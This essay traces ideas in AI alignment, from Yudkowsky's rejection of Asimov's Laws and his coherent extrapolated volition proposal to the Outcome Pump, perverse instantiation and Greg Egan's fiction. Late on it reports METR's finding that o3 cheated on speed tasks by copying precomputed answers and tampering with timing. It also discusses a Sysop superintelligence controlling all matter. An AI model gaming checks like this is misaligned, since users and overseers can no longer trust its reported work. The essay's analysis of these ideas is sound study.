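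Six hundred years later Caroline, one of the oldest people alive, passes the time by dying in elaborate and painful ways and being restored by the machine. She tracks down its creator, Lawrence, and discovers that he has no real control over it. An order to let people die again would conflict with Asimov's First Law, which takes priority over obedience. Eventually they find a way to force the machine to undo the change.

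In his notes on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams calls this situation a "Second Law lock-out". He says that Lawrence did not know later theories about goal systems, and that by their standards Prime Intellect is "under-engineered in several important ways". The notes use "Seed AI" and "Friendliness", two of Yudkowsky's terms, so Williams had probably read the institute's work or heard about it from someone who had. In this case the institute influenced a novelist, though only after he had finished the book.

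### Asimov in *Creating Friendly AI*

In 1998 Yudkowsky gave Asimov some credit for showing how an order to serve humans might fail. But three years later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he called the Laws "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more" and said that using them to control an AI would be like building starships around *Star Trek*'s warp drive.

He had two objections. The first was that a mind makes decisions by thinking, and a programmer cannot specify thoughts in advance like lines of code. The second was that the Laws would set the machine against itself even if somebody could install them. Suppose programmers force an AI to keep a rule that does not fit with the rest of its thinking. The AI will regard the rule as an error, and because it can modify itself, the programmers add an inhibition against removing the rule. They then need another to protect the inhibition,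 and more to interrupt the AI whenever it thinks of a new approach to the question. Eventually every sign of intelligence in the machine looks like a threat to the programmers. He called this the Adversarial Swamp.

Yudkowsky wanted goodness to be an AI's own aim, not a restraint on its other aims. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He illustrated this with Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which a clay servant called Dorfl becomes its own owner and has to decide for itself what it will not do. A list of fiction with relevant plot elements at the back of *Creating Friendly AI* includes books by Pratchett, Vinge, Egan and Stanisław Lem, but nothing by Asimov. His name appears there only in the adjectives "Asimov-coerced" and "Asimov-coercive", for minds forced to obey.

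He also expected the Laws to appeal to legislators, because a court could check whether programmers had included some supposedly unbreakable rule but not whether they had given an AI a good will. This was one of his reasons for opposing regulation.

Yudkowsky was nearly as impatient with stories about wishes, which is more surprising given what he wrote later. He divided them into two kinds. In the diabolic kind, a resentful spirit looks for a way to interpret the wish that will hurt the person who made it, so a man who asks for renewed youth becomes a baby. In the golemic kind, a creature without common sense takes an order literally and polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper, an example from Pratchett. He thought that people raised such cases far too often, because the diabolic stories assume humanlike resentment and the golemic ones assume a failure of understanding that minds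 can evidently avoid. People who decide to cross a street, for example, do not worry that they will take "crossing" to mean paving it over. If an AI generated its own good intentions, he argued, it would interpret them as reliably as people interpret theirs.

### A campaign timed to a film

The film *I, Robot*, named after Asimov's story collection, gave the institute a chance to reach a larger public in 2004. 20th Century Fox planned to release it on 16 July, and in May the institute asked for help with a website about the Laws. This appeal, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), was kinder to Asimov than Yudkowsky had been. It acknowledged that Asimov had often explored the Laws' failures, and it proposed to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

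The campaign's site opened the day before the film *I, Robot*, with plans for articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog and a reading list. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004), the institute's executive director, wrote that people often took the Laws seriously as a guide for future AI, though he named nobody who did. He called the constraints in the film extremely dangerous and contrasted them with the institute's own technical research. The next day, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, by tyleremerson and Carr, appeared on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, with a notice of the campaign above a review of the film.

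The film was an odd target, since it does not recommend the Laws either. Its central computer concludes from the Laws that it must take control of people to protect them, much as Williamson's humanoids do. Some researchers thought the discussion premature. Protein's *Asimov's Moral Code For Robots* quotes Alan Bundy of Edinburgh University as saying that the difficulty was "building something that would understand them" and that this was well beyond the state of the art. Yudkowsky had thought the difficulty was that a machine might understand the Laws perfectly and have no reason to care about them.

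### Coherent extrapolated volition

In the same month as the appeal for the website, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an alternative to rules in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He suggested that the first superintelligence should find out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wanted to be, and then act on that.

Yudkowsky explained the basic idea with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky called Fred's request his "decision" and used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

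The same reasoning also applies beyond missing facts. Fred might plan to murder Steve and give a high-minded reason when his real motive is hatred. If he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, a wiser Fred would reject the plan, so murdering Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

The AI would estimate the volitions of everybody alive and act where they agreed. Yudkowsky listed three things that should make it cautious: spread, when it can't predict what someone would want; muddle, when that person's wishes contradict each other; and distance, when the person as they are now couldn't easily follow the reasoning behind the conclusion. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the estimates became too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

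*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* also contains a clear argument against short lists of principles. Yudkowsky imagined a person's values as a sum of many parts:

U = U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + … + U₂₄₅

If programmers copy only the first ten parts into a machine, it will give up any amount of the other 235 for the slightest gain in the ten. Suppose it must choose between a world that scores 90 for safety and 90 for liberty and one that scores 91 for safety and 0 for liberty. People who value both equally would prefer the first, by 180 to 91, but a machine that values only safety would choose the second, which is roughly the world of "With Folded Hands".

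Yudkowsky used Williamson's story as his example of this failure, but he thought the failure was unlikely. The humanoids have the goal that Sledge meant to give them, and Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI the intended goal was the hard part. He thought somebody who trained an AI on pictures of smiling people would more likely get a solar system full of microscopic smiley faces. "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya," he wrote of careless programmers, who he thought mostly wouldn't trap anyone in Williamson's story or in *Prime Intellect*.

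He also asked why the AI should consult everybody, including people whose values he detested. He imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs, to work out what they would think if they knew more, and to include the whole world. He followed the same advice because they would want him to.

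Yudkowsky's proposal had serious problems, and he raised several himself. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two: the proposal would be extremely hard to implement, and human values might not converge. Yudkowsky also worried that only a fifth of humanity might turn out to care about kindness, and that the rest might then vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. He considered adding a bill of rights to forbid this but refused, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and accept or reject it.

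Two days after writing the essay, he declared it obsolete. He had confused a method for finding out what arrangements people want with a description of arrangements they might like to live under. He also feared that people would enjoy speculating about the results too much, so he announced fees for speculating on the SL4 list, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

The programmers of an AI that followed volition would not write a list, so it would not fail because they had left something off. But they would still have to define what counts as knowing more or growing wiser, and they could get that wrong. Yudkowsky says he began to think about volition when he read Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

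### The burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) returns to the stories he had dismissed in 2001. It replaces the genie with the Outcome Pump, a wish-granting machine that has no mind and so cannot resent or misunderstand its owner.

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine. After an outcome, the pump may reset time so that events run again, possibly with a different result. The owner sets the chance of a reset for each kind of outcome. The final chance of an outcome is therefore proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by the chance that the pump does not reset time after it. If the pump resets 99 per cent of the time after heads and 1 per cent of the time after tails, the odds that a fair coin ends up tails are 99 to 1.

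Suppose a man in a wheelchair has one of these pumps in his pocket when fire traps his elderly mother in a building. The pump does not understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. He shows it a photograph of her so it can recognise her body, sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the centre of the building, and presses Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body into the air, away from the centre.

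The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets a future in which the owner presses it. He would certainly regret the explosion, but a future can avoid the reset either because he doesn't regret it or because he never reaches the button. In this case, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, so the ones below are invented to illustrate when the pump behaves like this. Each "result" is the final chance of the outcome.

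| Outcome | Ordinary chance | Gentle setting keeps | Result | Steep setting keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in a trillion | Under 0.1% |
| Firefighters bring her out | 10% | 1 in 2 | 85% | 1 in a billion | 9% |
| An explosion throws her far away | 1 in a million | 99 in 100 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in a thousand | 91% |

The example is as much about how hard the machine searches as about how badly the man words his wish. The pump works well on the gentle setting, where it does little more than improve the odds of something that might have happened anyway, and firefighters rescue people much more often than exploding gas mains throw them across the street. The disaster requires the steep setting, which rewards extra distance so heavily that a freak event beats an ordinary rescue. Yudkowsky had a reason to assume a steep setting, because someone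 who wants the best possible result without knowing what is possible has to keep rewarding improvement however far it goes.

He could add a condition that the building must not explode. His mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could forbid that too, but he would have to keep adding conditions until he had recorded his judgement of every possible course of events. A real group, the Open-Source Wish Project, had tried to write safe wishes this way. Its wish for immortality specified how fast the wisher's injuries should heal compared with the average, and how many days a year he could be ill.

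The man wanted his mother to go on living, without being burned or terrified, and to return to the people she knows. He would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky goes on to harder cases, such as a convicted murderer who dies saving her, or a mother who has only eighteen months to live. People can form an opinion about most of these cases when they meet them, but nobody could have listed them all beforehand.

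Rescuers do not need the list, because it would never occur to them to blow up the building. This makes the wish look safer than it is. Yudkowsky gives a similar case from biology, in which some biologists thought that animals would restrain their breeding if natural selection favoured small populations, because they had considered only the solutions they would have liked themselves. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of young females.

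Wiener had made a similar argument with the monkey's paw, but the pump makes it clearer why such wishes go wrong. Very many outcomes satisfy the stated condition and ruin everything else, and a strong enough search for extreme results will find one.

### Complexity of value and perverse instantiation

Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." People at the institute came to call this thesis the complexity of value. Complexity here means the length of a description. A human brain is finite, so some finite description would cover all the judgements its owner would ever make, but even the shortest one may be enormous. In that case, no single principle, such as pleasure or survival, would summarize those judgements well.

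Muehlhauser's *Value Is Complex and Fragile* retells the story of the fire for a general audience and adds an example about baking a cake. Someone explaining how to bake one to a mind without human common sense would have to tell it not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. In a scholarly book, Muehlhauser and Helm describe the problem as a "Golem Genie", which would enforce with great precision, throughout the universe, whatever moral principles people gave it. If they chose maximum pleasure, it would fill the universe with digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience for ever. Muehlhauser and Helm cite Pratchett for the golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper, a joke from a comic fantasy that reached them through the institute's 2001 report.

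The examples make a good case that values are complicated, but that alone does not make a simple instruction dangerous. People give each other short instructions all the time. Yudkowsky allowed for this by exempting genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A weak machine with an incomplete goal is a nuisance, and it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding extreme ways to satisfy that goal.

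The thesis also allows some short instructions. Yudkowsky thought "Do what I should wish for" was safe to say to a genie that shared the speaker's values. The phrase works by referring to something complicated that exists elsewhere. Coherent extrapolated volition was an attempt to make such a reference precise enough for a machine.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named the general failure "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres.

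Bostrom's machine isn't spiteful, though the word "perverse" suggests it is. It may know that its programmers would be appalled. But its goal is to make people happy by the criterion the programmers wrote down, and knowing what they meant changes its behaviour only if it has some reason to act on their intentions.

### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Bundy's difficulty has largely disappeared. Today's language models can explain the Three Laws and what is wrong with the humanoids, and can reject blowing up a building as a way to empty it. Nobody had to write out a list of exceptions, because the models learned from a huge amount of human writing.

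Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, made the strongest version of this objection in October 2023. He argued that human values had once seemed almost impossible to put into a form that a program could use. A language model that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person comes close to being such a form. If so, part of the problem turned out to be easier than the institute had expected, and the institute should be less pessimistic. This version of the objection does not accuse the institute of expecting superintelligent machines to be stupid.

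In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay, denying that he had argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because somebody has to get a superintelligence to want something that complex.

The older documents mostly support him. In 2001 he thought the danger of misunderstood orders was overrated, and in 2004 he considered choosing a good goal easier than building a machine that would pursue any chosen goal without wiping out humanity. But most readers of the 2007 essay would not have known this. The essay focuses on the impossibility of writing everything down, and Barnett was right that language models have made this much less of an obstacle. The man in the wheelchair could now use a model to evaluate each possible future and set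 the chance of a reset.

That would be a great improvement, but it might not be enough on a steep setting. Suppose the model wrongly gives its highest rating to one terrible future in a million. The error would hardly matter in ordinary use, but a pump that searches for the highest-rated future will tend to find that terrible one, just as it found the explosion. Using a model's judgement as a target therefore requires it to be reliable in very strange cases, which are also the hardest to test.

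The other reply is that understanding a value does not mean being motivated by it. A swindler may understand better than anyone what his victims want and still cheat them. "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a LessWrong post from 2013, applies the orthogonality thesis to wishes.

A small real case came in June 2025, when METR reported that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Asked to make a program faster, o3 took the answer the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user had wanted, it said no ten times out of ten. Bundy's 2004 worry doesn't explain this, because o3 understood the request.

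METR's example involves cheating on a test, and a model that sometimes cheats may still usually do what its users mean. Developers teach models about human preferences and train them to act on those preferences, and everyday experience suggests that this works fairly well. But the training rewards what graders can measure. If a model can get a high score without doing the work, training may strengthen its habit of seeking the score, and a better understanding of the user's wishes will not necessarily weaken that habit.

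## Greg Egan's novels: minds as software, and a critic of the institute

Yudkowsky traced his idea of volition to *Diaspora*, a novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. According to Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), Egan was born in Perth in 1961, earned a degree in mathematics and worked as a programmer, mostly for medical researchers, until he began writing full time in 1992. His early novels treat a mind as a program that could run on a brain or anything else that carries out the same steps. Yudkowsky called one of them, *Permutation City*, "simply the best science-fiction book ever written". The LessWrong post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes this praise with some irony, because the post is about a later novel in which Egan mocked the institute.

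Egan took an existing idea, that a mind could be software, and added a detailed picture of how such minds might live. Moravec had described uploading in 1988, and Yudkowsky defined an upload in 2001 by Moravec's procedure, in which tiny robots replace the brain's neurons one at a time. Yudkowsky disagreed with Egan's novels as often as he borrowed from them.

| Use | What happens in Egan | What Yudkowsky did with it |
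|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Captors make a detective loyal to them (*Quarantine*) | Recommended it as a fair treatment of a coerced mind, 2001 |
| Named principle | "It all adds up to normality" (*Quarantine*) | Made it a rule for interpreting physics, 2008 |
| Source of an idea | Nobody may help a citizen who has gone mad (*Diaspora*) | Began to think about volition |
| Disagreement | Independent digital cities live in peace (*Diaspora*) | Argued for a single system to keep the peace, 2001 |
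| Disagreement | A man happily carves table legs for ever (*Permutation City*) | Described better ways to enjoy a long future, 2008 |

### Loyalty and normality in *Quarantine*

*Quarantine* (1992) takes place in the 2060s, about thirty years after an opaque sphere cut the solar system off from the stars. An organisation called the Ensemble captures Nick Stavrianos, a detective looking for a missing woman, and gives him a "loyalty mod", software that rearranges his neurons so that he sincerely wants to serve it. He knows exactly what his captors have done and doesn't want them to undo it. Other people with the same mod notice that it makes them loyal to the Ensemble without specifying what the Ensemble is. They decide that the true Ensemble is whatever they, its most loyal members, believe it to be, which lets them work against the people who run the organisation without feeling disloyal.

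Yudkowsky probably had this gap in mind in 1998, when he credited Egan and Asimov with the point that an order to serve humans would fail if "humans" could come to mean robots. In both cases the rule stays in force, but the mind changes what the words refer to.

In the novel's physics, a quantum object exists in many possible states until a human brain observes it, which destroys all but one of them. Aliens built the sphere because human astronomers were destroying them by looking at the sky. A few people learn to delay this collapse and then choose an outcome they like, however unlikely. Nick can no longer tell how much of this is still going on around him, and reassures himself with the sentence "It all adds up to normality."

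Yudkowsky adopted the sentence but rejected the physics. In "Living in Many Worlds", a 2008 post from his series on quantum mechanics, he defended the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens and observation destroys nothing. Some readers found this disturbing and wondered, for example, whether fastening a seat belt in this world made it more likely that another self would leave his unfastened. He told them to remember "Egan's Law". As LessWrong's *Egan's law* puts it, apples did not stop falling when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. If quantum mechanics is true, it was already true when people formed their expectations about seat belts, so it gives them no reason to drive differently.

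The forum's members have been less careful about the source. LessWrong's *Adding Up to Normality* first credited the phrase to *Permutation City*, and an editor later corrected it, according to its revision history. A contributor also suggested that Egan meant the phrase literally, and it may well be a pun, because the characters in *Quarantine* spend much of the book on dice, coins and silver ions, and the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to one.

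*Adding up to normality*, a critical post, argues that the law is incoherent if it is meant to be stricter than a rule of thumb. A strict version would require every true everyday sentence, such as "the apple is green", to have a true counterpart in the theory. But science often shows that everyday beliefs were false, such as the belief that the Sun went round the Earth. The law can survive this objection if "normality" means how things appear, not what people believe about them, since the Sun still appears to rise. It then requires only that a theory fit the observations, which is how Yudkowsky used it.

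The law is harder to apply to ethics. The "weaker extension" given on LessWrong is that a moral theory should end up explaining why people shouldn't eat babies, rather than why they should. In physics, one can separate the sunrise from theories about it, but in ethics there is less to observe apart from people's convictions, so the extension mostly amounts to advice to keep the convictions one is surest of. This advice is conservative, but it would have been useful to the younger Yudkowsky. In 1998 he was prepared to accept the extinction of humanity if it gave birth to something greater, and a theory with that conclusion clearly fails the test about babies.

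### Copies and dust

Fantasy Literature's *Permutation City by Greg Egan* describes a mid-twenty-first century in which people can upload their minds but computing power is scarce and expensive. The uploads, called Copies, run quickly if they are rich and very slowly if they are poor. Many cannot bear the life, and the Irish Times' *Reader's Choice* says they tend to go mad in surroundings that evolution never prepared them for.

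Paul Durham, who experiments on Copies of himself, arrives at what the novel calls dust theory. His reasoning has four steps.

1. A computer simulates a brain as a long series of states. Durham's Copy counts to ten, and notices nothing when the computer runs slowly or pauses between one state and the next.
2. The computer then produces the states in a shuffled order, and spreads the work over machines in different parts of the world. The Copy still experiences counting from one to ten, because in each state he remembers having said the earlier numbers.
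3. Durham concludes that the states need no physical connection with one another. They form one mind only because they fit together as one mind's experience.
4. In that case they don't need a computer either. Among all the events in the universe, which he calls dust, some scattered collection can be read as any series of states at all. Every possible mind therefore exists already.

Durham acts on this theory by selling rich Copies a place in a digital city. He starts the city on a real computer and lets the computer stop after a short time, but the city carries on in the dust for thousands of years of its own time.

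The second and fourth steps are the weakest. A computer normally has to work out the first nine seconds of a simulation before it can work out the tenth, so a shuffled run may only replay what an orderly run has already produced. The fourth step relies on the words "can be read as". With a complicated enough key, anybody can read a heap of dust as a mind or a railway timetable, but then most of the information is in the key, not the dust.

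Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, though he says on his website that he has yet to hear a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. His own objection is empirical. If every arrangement that contained an observer existed, most observers would be surrounded by chaos, because chaotic arrangements far outnumber orderly ones. If only thirty yes-or-no details of the surroundings could vary without disturbing the observer's mind, there would be 2³⁰ possible combinations, or more than a billion, and just one would have every detail in order. But people see the same physical laws wherever they look, which is strong evidence against the theory in its pure form.

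Yudkowsky later used dust theory in a story that combines elements of Egan and Vinge. In his non-fiction, he wrote more about one of the city's inhabitants.

### The man who carved table legs

Peer, a stowaway in the city, has all the time he could want and avoids boredom by editing his own tastes. His "exoself", software that manages his mind from outside, gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written hundreds of comic operas and proved theorems that nobody else will ever read. He now loves carving table legs, has made 162,329 of them, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

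In "Complex Novelty", a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the early Egan was his favourite science fiction author and *Permutation City* his favourite of the early books, but he called this passage "utterly horrifying". He wrote that if this were all the future had to offer, he wasn't sure he could bring himself to try to reach it. The post is part of his series on "fun theory", about what a future worth having would contain. He suggested that readers could take the whole series as a reply to Egan that lists the ways Egan's uploaded civilisations fail at having fun.

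Yudkowsky's complaint was that Peer, though he enjoys himself, stopped learning long ago. After the first few thousand table legs, he can learn nothing from making another, and he still enjoys it only because he has removed the boredom that would have made him look for something else. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep meeting challenges that were new in a deep sense. As they exhausted the ones suited to human minds, they could become more intelligent and find harder ones.

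Peer chose this life and harms nobody, which is a good reason not to stop him, but people designing a future also have to decide what to hope for. Egan didn't present Peer as an ideal. Farnell's *Attempting Immortality* (2000) opens with a passage from the novel in which a character wonders where the line falls between radical self-transformation and death, and Peer seems to live very close to that line.

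Yudkowsky's remedy works only if there is something above human intelligence for people to grow into. If greater minds were just faster and had more memory, they would run out of interesting problems in the same order as humans, but sooner. Egan believes something close to this view of greater minds, and it became his main disagreement with the institute.

### How *Diaspora* grows a mind

*Diaspora* (1997) opens in 2975. According to Publishers Weekly, its people fall into three groups. "Fleshers" have biological bodies, though some have altered their genes so much that they can hardly talk to the rest. "Gleisners" are conscious robots. The largest group, the citizens, are software and live in "polises", computers that each house a whole society.

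The first chapter follows the making of a citizen called Yatima, who has no parents. A program with no mind of its own takes a string of code that works like a genome and changes a few instructions to forms no earlier citizen had. It then runs the code, which builds a network of simple parts, much as genes guide the growth of an embryo's brain. The network receives images and sounds from the polis's library and learns to recognise patterns in them. It meets other citizens and learns to predict them, which requires representing what each knows about the others. Eventually it finds that one of the people they are thinking about is itself, and becomes aware that it exists.

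None of these steps requires a mysterious ingredient, and the chapter shows where one might have seemed necessary. Egan assumes that a real program built this way would be conscious and shows what follows, so the chapter is not evidence that it would be. Looking back after twenty years, a writer in The New Atlantis thought the novel explored the digital generation of minds in more detail than such fiction usually did.

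Citizens can also edit their values. On Five Books, a site where experts recommend books, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that a citizen can decide to love mathematics for a while, or adopt a worldview and then drop it. He thinks this raises, in its purest form, the existentialists' question of how to live. This ability also complicates the argument about Gandhi and the pill, which assumes that a mind will refuse to change its goals. A citizen who tries out a passion for mathematics presumably has some longer-lasting wish for variety, which the experiment serves. The citizen must trust that the new self will want to change back.

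The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, chose *Diaspora* for a list of five books on "big history", the study of the past and future on the largest timescales. It was the only novel on the list, according to Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*. Ord called it "the deepest account I've seen of how much the human condition could change". Violent crime in the polises, he said, is "not against the law, but against the laws of physics". He said many old social problems disappear there because people are effectively immortal and nobody can hurt them unless they allow it.

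Ord's choice shows that people in this circle still valued Egan as a guide to the long-term future long after the institute was founded. But he praised the book as an account of what might change, and did not say it had persuaded him of anything about AI.

### The mad citizen and the hell polis

Under the same protection, once a new mind in Yatima's polis becomes aware of itself, nobody can interfere with it without its consent. The rule is built so deeply into the system that it has no exceptions. A citizen who goes mad may therefore spend an immense time in pain, too confused to ask for help or even to choose death.

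Yudkowsky objected to a passage in *Diaspora*, very probably this one, and wrote that it "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". The passage raises the problem that he later tried to solve with the concept of volition. A machine that may help people only when they ask must abandon the mad citizen. It could help him if it were allowed to act on what he would ask for in his right mind, but then somebody would have to define "right mind", and a wrong definition would be dangerous.

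In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed Egan's *Diaspora* at length. He called its future one of the most unusual in science fiction, though still far too human because it contained no superintelligences. He thought about the novel for more than a year before working out which character was its one tragic figure. He also thought Egan had not addressed why so many independent polises should be at peace just because everyone in them was free, immortal and rich.

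His argument is a dilemma about weapons. If attack is stronger than defence, a single aggressive polis can destroy the others. If defence is stronger, nobody can intervene in a "hell polis", where a ruling class creates trillions of conscious minds in order to torture them. Ord's remark about the laws of physics holds only in polises whose makers chose good laws.

Yudkowsky then imagined that each new AI founded its own polis. Most would be good, but he compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades inevitably appears. The total risk can be high even if each AI is very likely to be good. If each AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an aggressor, the chance of meeting at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ after *n* AIs, or 63 per cent after a thousand and over 99 per cent after five thousand. These illustrative figures assume that the danger from each new AI stays the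 same. The total risk might remain small if earlier AIs learned to spot and stop aggressors.

He concluded that a friendly superintelligence would probably make itself the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He called this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. People could do what they liked with their share of the solar system, but the Sysop would block any attempt to build a weapon or create a mind to torment, as a computer blocks an illegal instruction. He borrowed "Introdus", Egan's word for the mass migration into the polises, to describe the wave of uploading he expected the Sysop to offer. He also referred to AIs as "ve", the pronoun Egan gives to many of his citizens.

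The Sysop would solve both problems but create another. With many polises, people may survive some bad ones, but nobody would be outside the reach of a bad Sysop. Yudkowsky listed "It is unsafe to put all your eggs in one basket" among the factual claims that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to prefer many independent civilisations. He said the programmers should leave the decision to the AI, which only helps if they have already made it friendly.

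### *Zendegi* and the billionaire's money

Egan's *Zendegi* (2010) is set much closer to the present. *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan* (Letson 2010) describes its two parts, both set in Iran, the first during a popular uprising against the country's rulers in 2012 and the second in 2027–28. Martin is an Australian journalist who goes to report on the uprising, and Nasim is an Iranian exile. In the second part, Martin is dying and wants somebody to help bring up his young son. Nasim, who now works on virtual-reality games, uses scans of Martin's brain to train a program to respond as he would. The program is only a partial imitation of a person, and it turns out not to be good enough to help raise the boy. Nasim comes to think that anybody who wants to make a human mind in software should make a whole one.

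Two lesser targets look very much like people around the institute. Nate Caplan says he has an IQ of 160, offers Nasim half a million dollars, and wants to be the first person she uploads. His blog is called Overpowering Falsehood, a clear reference to Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both posted. The other target is the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which plans to build an AI that will design a better AI, and so on until "a being of truly God-like powers" appears, within weeks or perhaps hours. A billionaire leaves the project his fortune in the hope of immortality and dies disappointed, and the project turns his five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

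Egan barely exaggerates the project's aims, since Yudkowsky forecast similarly rapid progress in 1998. Egan is much less accurate about the money, because the institute never had anything close to five billion dollars. More importantly, the plot gives no reason to think self-improvement would fail, because a project can waste its donors' money whether or not its idea is sound.

The review quoted in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* calls the satire "a bit feeble" and says Egan is too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock people well. Some readers on LessWrong were more puzzled than offended. One pointed out that the novel warns against careless copying of minds, and that many of the people it mocks had organised because they worried about such things.

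Egan's concern about the suffering of artificial minds had grown since the 1990s. In *Permutation City*, characters let intelligent creatures evolve inside a simulated world. On his website he says he regrets treating this so uncritically, because billions of conscious creatures would have to struggle and die along the way. His story "Crystal Nights" (2008) treats the same project as a crime, and its creatures eventually escape from the rich man who bred them. Yudkowsky partly intended his Sysop to stop anyone from making "a tormentable AI on their home computer", so the two men were close on the ethics of artificial minds. But a character in "Crystal Nights" also defines the modern version of Pascal's Wager as "Sucking up to as many Transhumanists as possible", in case one of them turns into God. LessWrong's readers made the line one of their most popular quotations.

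On Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded to a different part of *Zendegi*, in which Caplan tries to buy his way to immortality. Many readers agree with Egan that wealth should not decide who gets to live on. According to one commenter's summary, Hanson asked what fairness would mean once people could copy themselves. Suppose two uploads have equal fortunes, and one makes 4,000 descendants while the other makes two. Each of the 4,000 is poor through no fault of their own, but sharing everything equally would reward whoever made the most copies. This is a serious difficulty for equal shares, though it does not show that the first uploads should go to people with half a million dollars.

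### A very large notebook

Egan gave his main reason for doubting superintelligence in a 2008 interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford (quoted in Blackford 2009, *Interview with Greg Egan*). He said that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them, in a certain sense, on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning. He supported this with Turing completeness, which means that a computer able to perform a few basic operations can be programmed to do any calculation that any other computer can do. He said that his 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspected that "something broadly similar" is true of minds and what they can understand. On this view, aliens a billion years old might think faster or know more facts, but people could understand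 whatever they said, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

Egan argues by analogy and says only that he suspects his conclusion is true. But his conclusion directly opposes Vinge's claim that superhuman minds cannot be predicted or understood. Hanson agreed with Egan on this question, as his 1998 goldfish argument against Vinge shows.

Yudkowsky accepted the premise about computers but not the conclusion about minds. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* explains that very different computers can simulate one another, given enough time and memory. It also says that even a slightly superhuman mind would be "fundamentally incomprehensible", and that a strong superintelligence might differ from a human as a human does from a chimpanzee or a dog. He wrote this seven years before the interview, so he wasn't answering Egan, but it shows that he thought the two claims were compatible.

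Chess helps show how both could be true. A program that examines 100,000 positions a second would look at 18 million in three minutes. A person with a notebook could follow the same instructions and, at a minute per position, would arrive at the same move after 34 years of nonstop work. In Egan's sense, nothing about the program is beyond human reach. But the person would lose the game on time, and might still be unable to say why the move was good.

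A reader of the interview made a related point with two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough for an expected score of about 91 per cent against Chessmaster. Turing completeness concerns what a machine could be programmed to do, so it is no reason to expect two minds on equally capable hardware to think equally well.

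Other readers questioned the step from calculating to understanding. One argued that an earthworm also has neurons, so by the same reasoning it could understand people. Egan can answer that his argument requires abstract reasoning, which earthworms lack. He would find it harder to answer the objection that someone may have to hold many parts of a complicated relationship in mind at once to understand it, and that writing them in a notebook doesn't achieve this. A commenter elsewhere said that if a human carried out a superintelligence's thoughts step by step, the whole arrangement might understand them while the human did not. This adapts Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules.

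Egan's position is still stronger than these objections suggest, because the aliens would presumably explain themselves. Einstein needed years to find general relativity, but a good student can learn it in a few months. If every deep idea can be broken into steps a person can follow, people may understand a great deal that they could never have discovered. Nobody knows whether every idea can be broken down this way. Egan's argument shows that humans could simulate any computable mind and makes it plausible that they could learn much of what it knows, but his claim that they could learn all of it is still a guess.

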